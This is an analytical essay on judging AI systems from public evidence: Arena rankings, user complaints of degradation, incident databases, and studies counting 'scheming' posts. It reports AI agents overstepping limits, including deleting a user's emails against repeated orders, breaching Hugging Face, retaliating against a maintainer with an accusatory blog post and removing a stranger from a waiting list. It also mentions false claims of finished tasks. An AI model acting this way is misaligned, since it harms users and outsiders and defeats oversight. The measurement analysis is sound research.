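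A perfectly rational reader can correct for buyers' self-selection if the website shows every past review in order, because the reader can work out what each buyer believed at the time. If the website shows only a summary, such as an average score, the reader needs stronger assumptions to learn the product's true quality. Real readers are unlikely to do either calculation. Chen, Li and Talluri (2019), in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*, model customers who take ratings at face value, and find that self-selection biases the ratings upward, especially for niche products. An AI tool for patent lawyers would be more exposed to this bias than a general chatbot.

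Reviewers are also self-selected. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, who found that buyers with extreme opinions are more likely to leave a review. An average of three stars may therefore come from a mix of delighted and furious customers, with few in between.

Readers learn faster when the reviews of a good product differ more from those of a bad one. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount that one review of a good product adds to the logarithm of the odds that it is good. Ignoring selection, suppose 80 percent of users like a useful chatbot and 60 percent like a useless one. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09, so roughly 33 reviews raise the odds twentyfold. Now suppose 80 percent of users like a safe chatbot and 79.9 percent like an unsafe one, because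 few users notice the harm. The same twentyfold increase takes nearly a million reviews.

### Crowd votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena collects opinions in a way that avoids several of these problems. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site picks the models, so a model's fans cannot seek it out, and it reveals the models' names only after the vote.

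Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. On the scale Arena uses, which comes from chess, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. Near the top of the ranking, where a few points may separate several models, a higher place can mean little more than a coin flip.

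The method estimates how two models would compare even if no user has compared them directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) list three of the assumptions this requires in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The comparisons must be an unbiased sample. Preferences must be consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. Direct or indirect comparisons must also link all the models.

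### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models and concluded that Arena's practices violated the first assumption. Some developers had tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the ranking.

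Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other developers' models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which they also submitted, scored 1,059 and 1,097. The table converts these and other disputed differences into win probabilities.

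| Difference in score | Win probability of the higher score | What the difference refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 51.6% | Arena's estimate of the gain from 50 private tests |
| 17 points | 52.4% | Two identical copies submitted by Singh and colleagues |
| 38 points | 55.4% | Two versions of a larger model |
| 100 points | 64.0% | Gain from 10 private versions in a simulation by Singh and colleagues |

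The simulated gain is the weakest part of the critique. The paper reports it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that new votes after a model's release make the bias disappear. The size of the gain does depend on the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, which is 20 points if the standard deviation is 10 and 100 points if it is 50.

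Arena also noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critique, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits even when the gap is chance. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response also didn't address cherry-picking.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but real differences between versions remain. Arena sees no need to remove those, because it thinks helping developers find their best model is good. Whether an outside observer should agree depends on whether voters like the qualities the observer needs.

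Arena votes may not identify the better model. In April 2025 a Llama 4 model called Maverick reached second place, which confused users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article on the dispute, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI and so has an interest in the matter, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Leaving ties aside, votes cast at random would have agreed with Surge about as often. The company says that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct, as one would expect if correctness is a credence quality, one that users can't easily judge even after reading the answer.

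Developers can also train models to please these voters. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70 percent increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model, not people, judges the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far a model would rise in the real ranking, but it suggests that some of the gain would be specific to Arena.

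Google and OpenAI had the best opportunity to do this, with an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all the data. Arena and its critics also disagreed about how much of the data open models received, but this seems to be mostly a difference in definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9 percent and objected that the critics had put it at 8.8 percent. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9 percent and other models with downloadable weights have 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

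### Arena's rules and business since the dispute

Arena has accepted some of the criticism. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, but Arena's official list of retired models had only 47. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 30, 2026, promises a public list of all retired models. If a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same one, which should prevent another case like Maverick.

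But the rules still let developers test multiple versions of a model in private, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Outsiders can examine the ranking code and part of the data, but they still can't see how many versions of a model did worse than the listed one, or by how much.

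Arena also now earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, according to its press release, LMArena (2026), which names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with. Its annualized revenue rose from $30 million at the end of 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. This doesn't show that payments affect the ranking, but Arena now depends on companies that care a great deal about their place in it.

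Besides collecting votes, Arena ranks AI agents by how they perform in real use. In August 2026 it added automated scores because signals from users take time to collect. UA.News reports a new alignment ranking from Arena, which covers unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. In the preliminary version, several OpenAI models led, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Users could easily miss such misconduct when voting on an answer, so the ranking could help outsiders find problems that votes do not reveal, depending on how well Arena can detect them.

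### Complaints that a model has become worse

Rankings treat a model as a fixed product, but developers keep changing the software and hardware that run it. Users often complain that a model has got worse. Many said so about Anthropic's Claude in August 2025, and they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that the company's own evaluations had missed.

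On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration.

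About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low rate per request could affect that many users. If a steady 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, each independently, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The errors were not actually independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a long series of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the reports contradictory.

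An ordinary test could easily miss such a fault. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model normally answers with 90 percent accuracy, chance moves the score by about one percentage point. If the fault misrouted 0.8 percent of the questions and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.7 points. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would make the drop even smaller. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users could notice the fault more easily than the tests could detect it, because it kept affecting the same people.

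At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its early public notices mentioned only "a small percentage" of requests, as Willison (2025) recorded on September 9. Anthropic published detailed figures on September 17. By then, one user had written "No, we weren't imagining it" in a blog post titled *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025).

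But users could have had the same impression even if there had been no fault. AI models choose their words partly at random, so some people will see more failures than usual by chance. If a million people each make 20 requests a day and one request in ten normally fails, about 11,000 of them will see six or more failures on any given day, at least three times the average. If a small share of these people post about it, they can fill a forum with sincere complaints about a model that hasn't changed.

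Users who do well with easy tasks may also move on to harder ones. If a model succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, a user who goes from one hard task in ten to five in ten will see the success rate fall from 87 to 75 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Complaints also influence one another, because a person who has just read that a model has become worse is more likely to blame the model for the next bad answer. A hundred such complaints, like a hundred adoptions in a cascade, are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

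A developer has little reason to publish a detailed report when it finds no fault, so Anthropic's postmortem cannot show how often such complaints are right. Many users suspect that Anthropic lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Anthropic says it never does this, but users have no direct way to check.

Specific complaints deserve more weight than vague ones. People will post that a model "feels dumber" in almost any month, so such a post is very little evidence of a fault. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer are very unlikely unless something is broken, so even a few independent reports of them should worry an observer. Anthropic says that descriptions of specific changes, examples of unexpected behavior and patterns across different uses helped it isolate the faults.

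## How a harm becomes a public incident record

When users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic could eventually check their complaints against its own servers. An outside observer can count only the harms that somebody has noticed, connected with an AI system and made public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from harm to public record as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

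### One harm and six filters

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take, follows its answer at home and injures his liver. The injury can enter a public incident record only if somebody detects it. He may feel sick for a few days, blame a virus and recover without having a blood test.

If a man overdoses on a dose a chatbot gave him and goes to a hospital, the doctors will probably discover the overdose. To attribute it to the chatbot, they need to know where he got the dose, but they may not ask, or he may be too embarrassed to say. Someone must then record the harm in a document that lasts, but the hospital's form may have no place to name a chatbot, and the patient may have deleted the conversation.

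Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality, and the patient's lawyer may tell him to keep quiet while they negotiate with the developer. The next filter is capture. If a local newspaper runs the story, the people or software behind an incident database still have to find it, and they are less likely to if the newspaper is in Portuguese. The last filter is scope, which means the story has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

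The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in a public record. A case has to get through every filter, so the pass rates multiply:

r = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it. If every filter passes half of the cases that reach it, r is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A thousand injuries would then produce about 16 records, even though no single filter looks especially strict.

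Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates, so the table uses invented rates to compare the liver injury with a fatal self-driving taxi crash.

| Filter | Fatal taxi crash | Liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Recording | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Capture | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Reporting probability | 0.81 | 0.0008 |

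At these rates, a crash is about a thousand times as likely to enter the database as a liver injury. If the database held ten of each, about 12 crashes and more than 12,000 liver injuries would have occurred. This distortion is called reporting bias, and it arises because some kinds of harm are more likely to be reported than others.

The filters can also change over time. Suppose a well-publicized lawsuit leads doctors to ask about chatbots, and attribution rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The number of recorded liver injuries will double even if the chatbots are no more dangerous. A bias that stays the same in both periods does cancel out, which is why Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers. But public attention to AI has changed a great deal in the past few years, and the filters have probably changed with it.

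### Which harms get through

Harms most easily enter the public record when they are sudden, dramatic and new, and obviously involve AI. They are also more likely to be recorded if the victim is an English-speaking individual who has money and is willing to talk, or if they occur in a regulated industry. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral in the United States and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates.

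Some harms are easy to detect but may not be attributed or disclosed. An algorithm's bias may become public only because somebody sues or academics survey the people it affected. Governments may suppress cases related to terrorism for national security reasons.

Slow, subtle and widely spread harms are the least likely to enter the public record, especially if they affect poor or remote communities. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a complaint, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

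A harm can become well documented despite weak evidence if victims or their families press for attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. The police never recovered an image, which hampered their investigation. But parents organized meetings and pressed the school to act, journalists followed the story, and it became one of the best-documented cases in the AI Incident Database. If the parents had kept quiet, there would probably have been no public record.

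### How three databases collect their cases

The AI Incident Database is modeled on the aviation industry's shared accident records, which are meant to let every airline learn from one airline's crash. Specialist teams investigate aviation accidents, but the database has no investigators and relies on volunteers and other contributors to submit public sources, mainly news articles. It defines an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. This is broader than the OECD's definition, which counts near misses as hazards rather than incidents.

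Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article and send it in, though some run keyword searches or use translation tools to cover other languages. Human editors then decide whether the submission describes a separate incident or belongs with an existing one.

A small group therefore has a lot of influence over what enters the record. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitted one, and that the most active were current or former editors. One of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The database contained seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues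 suspect this reflects the interests of a few editors. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of how much attention it received.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models, rather than volunteers, to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The software groups articles within a moving window of four days, so the monitor may record two events if newspapers cover a death and then, a month later, the resulting lawsuit.

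The OECD's monitor can also make the opposite mistake and combine many incidents into one entry. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, summarizes a news story about more than 300 separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues call such entries composite narratives. The monitor also picks up articles that explain a general pattern or describe a possible vulnerability.

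The third well-known collection is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from the public, has editors review them and makes its data available for free. It also covers controversies and automation that people might not call AI. Richards and colleagues consider the core data of the two collections similar, because both draw mainly on the general and trade press.

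### What the counts measure

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025. Much of this gap must come from differences in how the two collections work, since they draw on many of the same news stories.

Even counts from the same database can differ. Another analysis of the AI Incident Database gives 346 incidents for 2025 instead of 362, most likely because the analysts counted on different dates. Articles often appear months or years after an event, so editors keep adding incidents to past years, and an early count is lower than a later one. Analysts may also differ over whether an incident belongs to the year it happened or the year it entered the database.

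Running totals are also easy to misread. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Adding the two OECD figures gives over 14,500 "incidents", but more than a third of these are hazards that had not harmed anyone. By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had given an incident the identification number 1697, but it may contain fewer cases than that.

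Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count depends on such details. They searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three were safety tests and three were composite narratives, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, and its estimates for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two of the composite narratives. The count for 2025 could therefore be 6, 12 or about 100,000, depending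 on what the analyst counts.

The researchers estimate that chatbots behaved this way in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025, far more than any of these figures. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated from OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. It also can't be compared directly with the six individual cases, because few of the conversations can have ended in an injury that anyone could report. But it suggests that the databases miss nearly all of this behavior unless somebody gets hurt.

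Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases mainly to set a lower limit on harm. This is reasonable if the analyst removes duplicates and checks the allegations, but the limit may be too far below the true number to have much effect on a decision.

### What studies of the records can support

In aviation, the public record of an accident usually explains its cause. The editors of the AI Incident Database hoped that AI companies would supply similar explanations, and in 2023 they began to tag reports that contained a company's response. Richards and colleagues examined the result in a March 2025 copy of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

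Editors had tagged 163 reports, belonging to 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official responses that a developer or deployer had published on its own initiative. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 is consistent with its finding that 97 percent of the tagged reports did not qualify.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release. Another came from a company whose security robot had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

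The database is therefore of little use for learning why a system failed, but Richards and colleagues argue that it can still show how companies, victims and lawmakers react. In about 45 percent of all incidents, the same organization had developed and deployed the system, which makes it clear who was responsible. Yet such incidents made up only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a response. The researchers conclude that an identifiable culprit does not necessarily lead to more accountability.

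The evidence for this is uneven. Thirty-three percent of 48 is 16 incidents. An even spread of responses would give about 22, and the difference could be chance. The excess of cases with unknown culprits, 14 incidents against an expected 4 or 5, is too large to be chance. But in those cases there was no known company to respond, so the editors had tagged the reactions of parents, celebrities, police and legislators. This is good evidence that deepfakes provoke a public reaction, but little evidence of whether known companies answer for their mistakes.

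A single well-documented case can prove that a certain kind of harm happens. Comparing similar cases can also show, for instance, which victims obtained an investigation and which received only a blog post. But the proportions in the database do not show which systems are most dangerous. Large technology companies appear as developer or deployer in 35 percent of the incidents, and they also have the most users and attract the most journalists.

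### Scheming in the wild

News-based databases are especially likely to miss cases where an AI agent disobeys its user, because incidents such as a deleted folder rarely make the news. Software developers post about such incidents on X, often with a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched these posts for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the system's developer or user intends. They also included "scheming-related" behavior, such as disobedience without concealment. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

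The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then screened the posts with instructions to keep anything doubtful, and it kept 183,420. At this stage, these were only posts that might contain evidence of scheming, although the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

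A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts with their images and scored each from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post needed clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot, and scheming-related behavior had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial or the behavior was minor. In unclear cases, the model was supposed to choose the lower score.

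Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event. They first grouped posts with similar wording, then compared posts that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days, and finally checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

No incident scored 9, and one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not call for anything like this. In a milder case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had included only a small fraction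 of the incidents they identified.

The total depends heavily on the minimum score the researchers chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182.

They tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to show how often Claude passes a post it should reject. This error rate matters when more than 99 percent of posts should fail. If Claude wrongly passed only 0.2 percent of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 cases, or two in five, would be false.

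Even a genuine transcript may not show why an agent misbehaved. When a user told Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, it erased his entire drive, including years of photographs. It may have misunderstood him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence could explain most of the more harmful cases in their data. The loss is the same whatever the cause, but an observer studying whether AI systems deliberately deceive people learns much less from such a mistake than from a lie.

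### Whether attention explains the rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. To check whether people were just talking more about AI misbehavior, they compared the rise with the growth of two broader groups of posts.

| Posts on X | Oct 12 to Nov 12, 2025 | Feb 9 to Mar 12, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
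| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Incidents grew much faster than either group. For every 1,000 posts that passed the first screening, there were about two incidents in the first month and six in the last. Statistical tests showed that the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison rules out the possibility that the number of incidents merely followed the general volume of complaints, but it cannot show that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. Several new coding agents came out during these months, as did OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for running personal AI agents. Suppose twice as many people used agents by the end, and the share of misbehavior that users posted with a convincing screenshot rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000. The count would rise fivefold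 even if each agent misbehaved as often as before. General complaints about AI might hardly grow, because most of them come from people who don't use agents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible explanations for the rise. They also say that estimating how often a model schemes would require knowing how many times it could have schemed and didn't. Screenshots of ordinary mistakes by coding agents would have been a closer comparison. If those had also increased fivefold, wider use and more posting would probably account for the whole rise.

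### The Loss of Control Observatory in 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. The agent later apologized but could not put the stranger back on the list.

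The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents the July figure as a record, but much of July's increase was a return to an earlier level after an unusually quiet June. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, lists 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 a day from February 9 to March 12. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month.

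A constant count could hide an increase in misbehavior if users had become bored with posting such cases. News can also raise the count without any increase in misbehavior. In July, the public learned that a large group of AI agents had taken part in an attack on the software repository Hugging Face, and users who read about it may have been quicker to post about their own agents.

Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Developers use agents a great deal, can often see exactly what the agent did, and know other people who will find it interesting. An accountant whose agent invents a figure may never notice, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent one who does from posting about it. The observatory's count therefore mostly covers coding agents. The observatory says this count probably underestimates the true scale of the problem.

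The OECD monitor drew its entry on the July "surge" from press coverage of the observatory's figures, which come from posts on X. An observer who finds the entry, the coverage and the figures therefore has only one piece of evidence.

A paper from the AI Security Institute, which funds the observatory, criticized some studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lacking clear hypotheses and control conditions, and not defining scheming rigorously, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*. The observatory draws its cases from ordinary use, but it still relies on anecdotes and has no control group. Its definition of scheming is also broad enough to include agents that disobey openly, so "scheming" is a misleading name for many of its cases.

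### Sorting complaints on Reddit

Unlike Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who were looking for a particular kind of behavior, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which harms people describe without being given a list. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, the researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harms from AI, summarize them, and build a set of 12 main categories and 47 subcategories from the summaries.

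This approach finds harms that would hardly count as incidents in a news-based database. Some people grieve when a company discontinues their AI companion. Others complain that their employer has introduced AI too early. Reports of agents breaching users' privacy or security also increased during the period.

But some of the 575,000 posts describe fears about the future rather than harms that had happened. The researchers included these if the writer expressed real anxiety or distress. They also checked by hand 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70 percent were about harm from AI, which suggests that about 400,000 of the 575,000 belong in the count.

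The paper reports that the model caught 97 percent of the relevant posts, but this figure applies only to the balanced sample. It implies that about one of the 50 rejected posts, or 2 percent, was a mistake. In the full collection, the model rejected far more posts than it accepted. If it rejected about 5 million, a 2 percent error rate would mean 100,000 missed posts, and the share it caught would fall to about 80 percent. One mistake in 50 posts is too little evidence to be sure of either figure.

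How the researchers chose the forums may also affect the trends. They selected the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then examined posts from those forums going back to January 2025. Some forums will have qualified because of a temporary rise in complaints during those two months, so complaints could appear to grow toward the end of the period even if they had not grown on Reddit as a whole. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population. Rowe and colleagues describe the posts as partial and noisy traces of harm, and suggest using them as an early warning for other research to follow up.

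### Asking people to report

Posts on X and Reddit often lack basic details because they were not written to help anyone evaluate a system. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately collecting reports. Their first example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. So many users complained online that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues worry about subtler problems that never go viral.

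The proposal has three parts. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences that they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns then lead to action, such as an investigation, a warning or a return to an earlier version of the system. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. Reports that seem unremarkable individually can together reveal that a side effect is more frequent than expected, and researchers then investigate it.

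Incident databases collect news about any AI system, so they seldom contain enough similar reports about one system to describe how it behaves. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital that collects error reports about software that writes notes of doctors' appointments. Suppose 12 of 40 reports concern pregnancy complications, which account for 5 percent of appointments. If errors were spread evenly, the hospital would expect two. It can tell doctors to check those notes more carefully without knowing how many errors went unreported, because underreporting doesn't change the proportions if errors from all appointments are equally likely to be reported. But if the maternity ward is more conscientious about reporting, the software might not actually make more errors in those notes.

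Such a system would mainly help with disclosure and capture, since people would know where to send a report and the administrator would not have to search for it. It could sometimes also help with attribution. A person whose bank denies them a loan usually cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them. In another example from Dai and colleagues, an activist group collects reports from many applicants and finds that the bank rejects financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate, which no individual applicant could have discovered.

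Detection would remain a problem, because the patient who blames a virus for his symptoms has no reason to fill in a form. As of mid-2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. How much outside observers could learn from one would depend heavily on who ran it. A developer could compare each report with the conversation behind it, but might not share the results. An independent organization could publish its findings, though it would have to rely on users to supply their conversations.

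## What developers disclose and what the law makes them report

Developers have their systems' logs, their own test results, and models that nobody outside the company has used, so they do not depend on complaint forms. Outside observers can see the part of this information that a developer chooses to publish and, if a regulator shares it, the part that the law requires the developer to report. They can sometimes also learn something when a developer discloses nothing.

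### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm will usually have to reveal what it privately knows about its product. Suppose every developer has tested its chatbot and knows its safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie, because auditors check every published score.

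If no developer published its score, observers would assume a score of 50 for each. Any developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. The rest would average 25, so those above 25 would gain by publishing too, which would lower the average of the remaining developers to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling. It requires no disclosure law, as long as observers assume that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

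Observers can do this only if they know that the developer has a score. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't. Let *p* be the share of developers that have tested their chatbots, and *t* the score at which a developer does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet. The silent developers are then of two kinds. Those that never tested make up 1 − *p* of all developers and average 50, while those hiding a score below *t* make up *p* × *t*/100 and average *t*/2. Observers can't tell them apart and assign them all the same average, which must equal *t*:

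*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*/100]

If three in four developers have tested, *t* is about 33. Half of the silent developers have not tested, and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Observers would therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 33, even if its actual score is 20. If 96 percent have tested, *t* falls to about 17, so more testing makes bad results harder to hide even when nobody has to publish them.

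Unraveling also stops early if disclosure harms the developer. Suppose every developer has tested, but publishing does as much harm as losing ten points. The cutoff then satisfies *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20 and a fifth of developers keep quiet. Accident reports can be especially damaging to the developer. A candid one may show what engineers knew and when. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next accident.

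People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, participants overestimated the numbers others had chosen not to reveal.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public learned of several cases in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorized and affected outsiders. Dye's problem is easy to see in these cases, because the developers themselves went weeks or months without knowing what had happened.

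The best-known case is the attack on the software repository Hugging Face. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. An outside observer could therefore have concluded very little from AI companies' silence on July 17.

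Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers then found similar cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organizations during tests going back to April. In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, two of which Hoefer describes.

| What happened | When | Who noticed | When and how the public learned |
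|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on July 21, from OpenAI |
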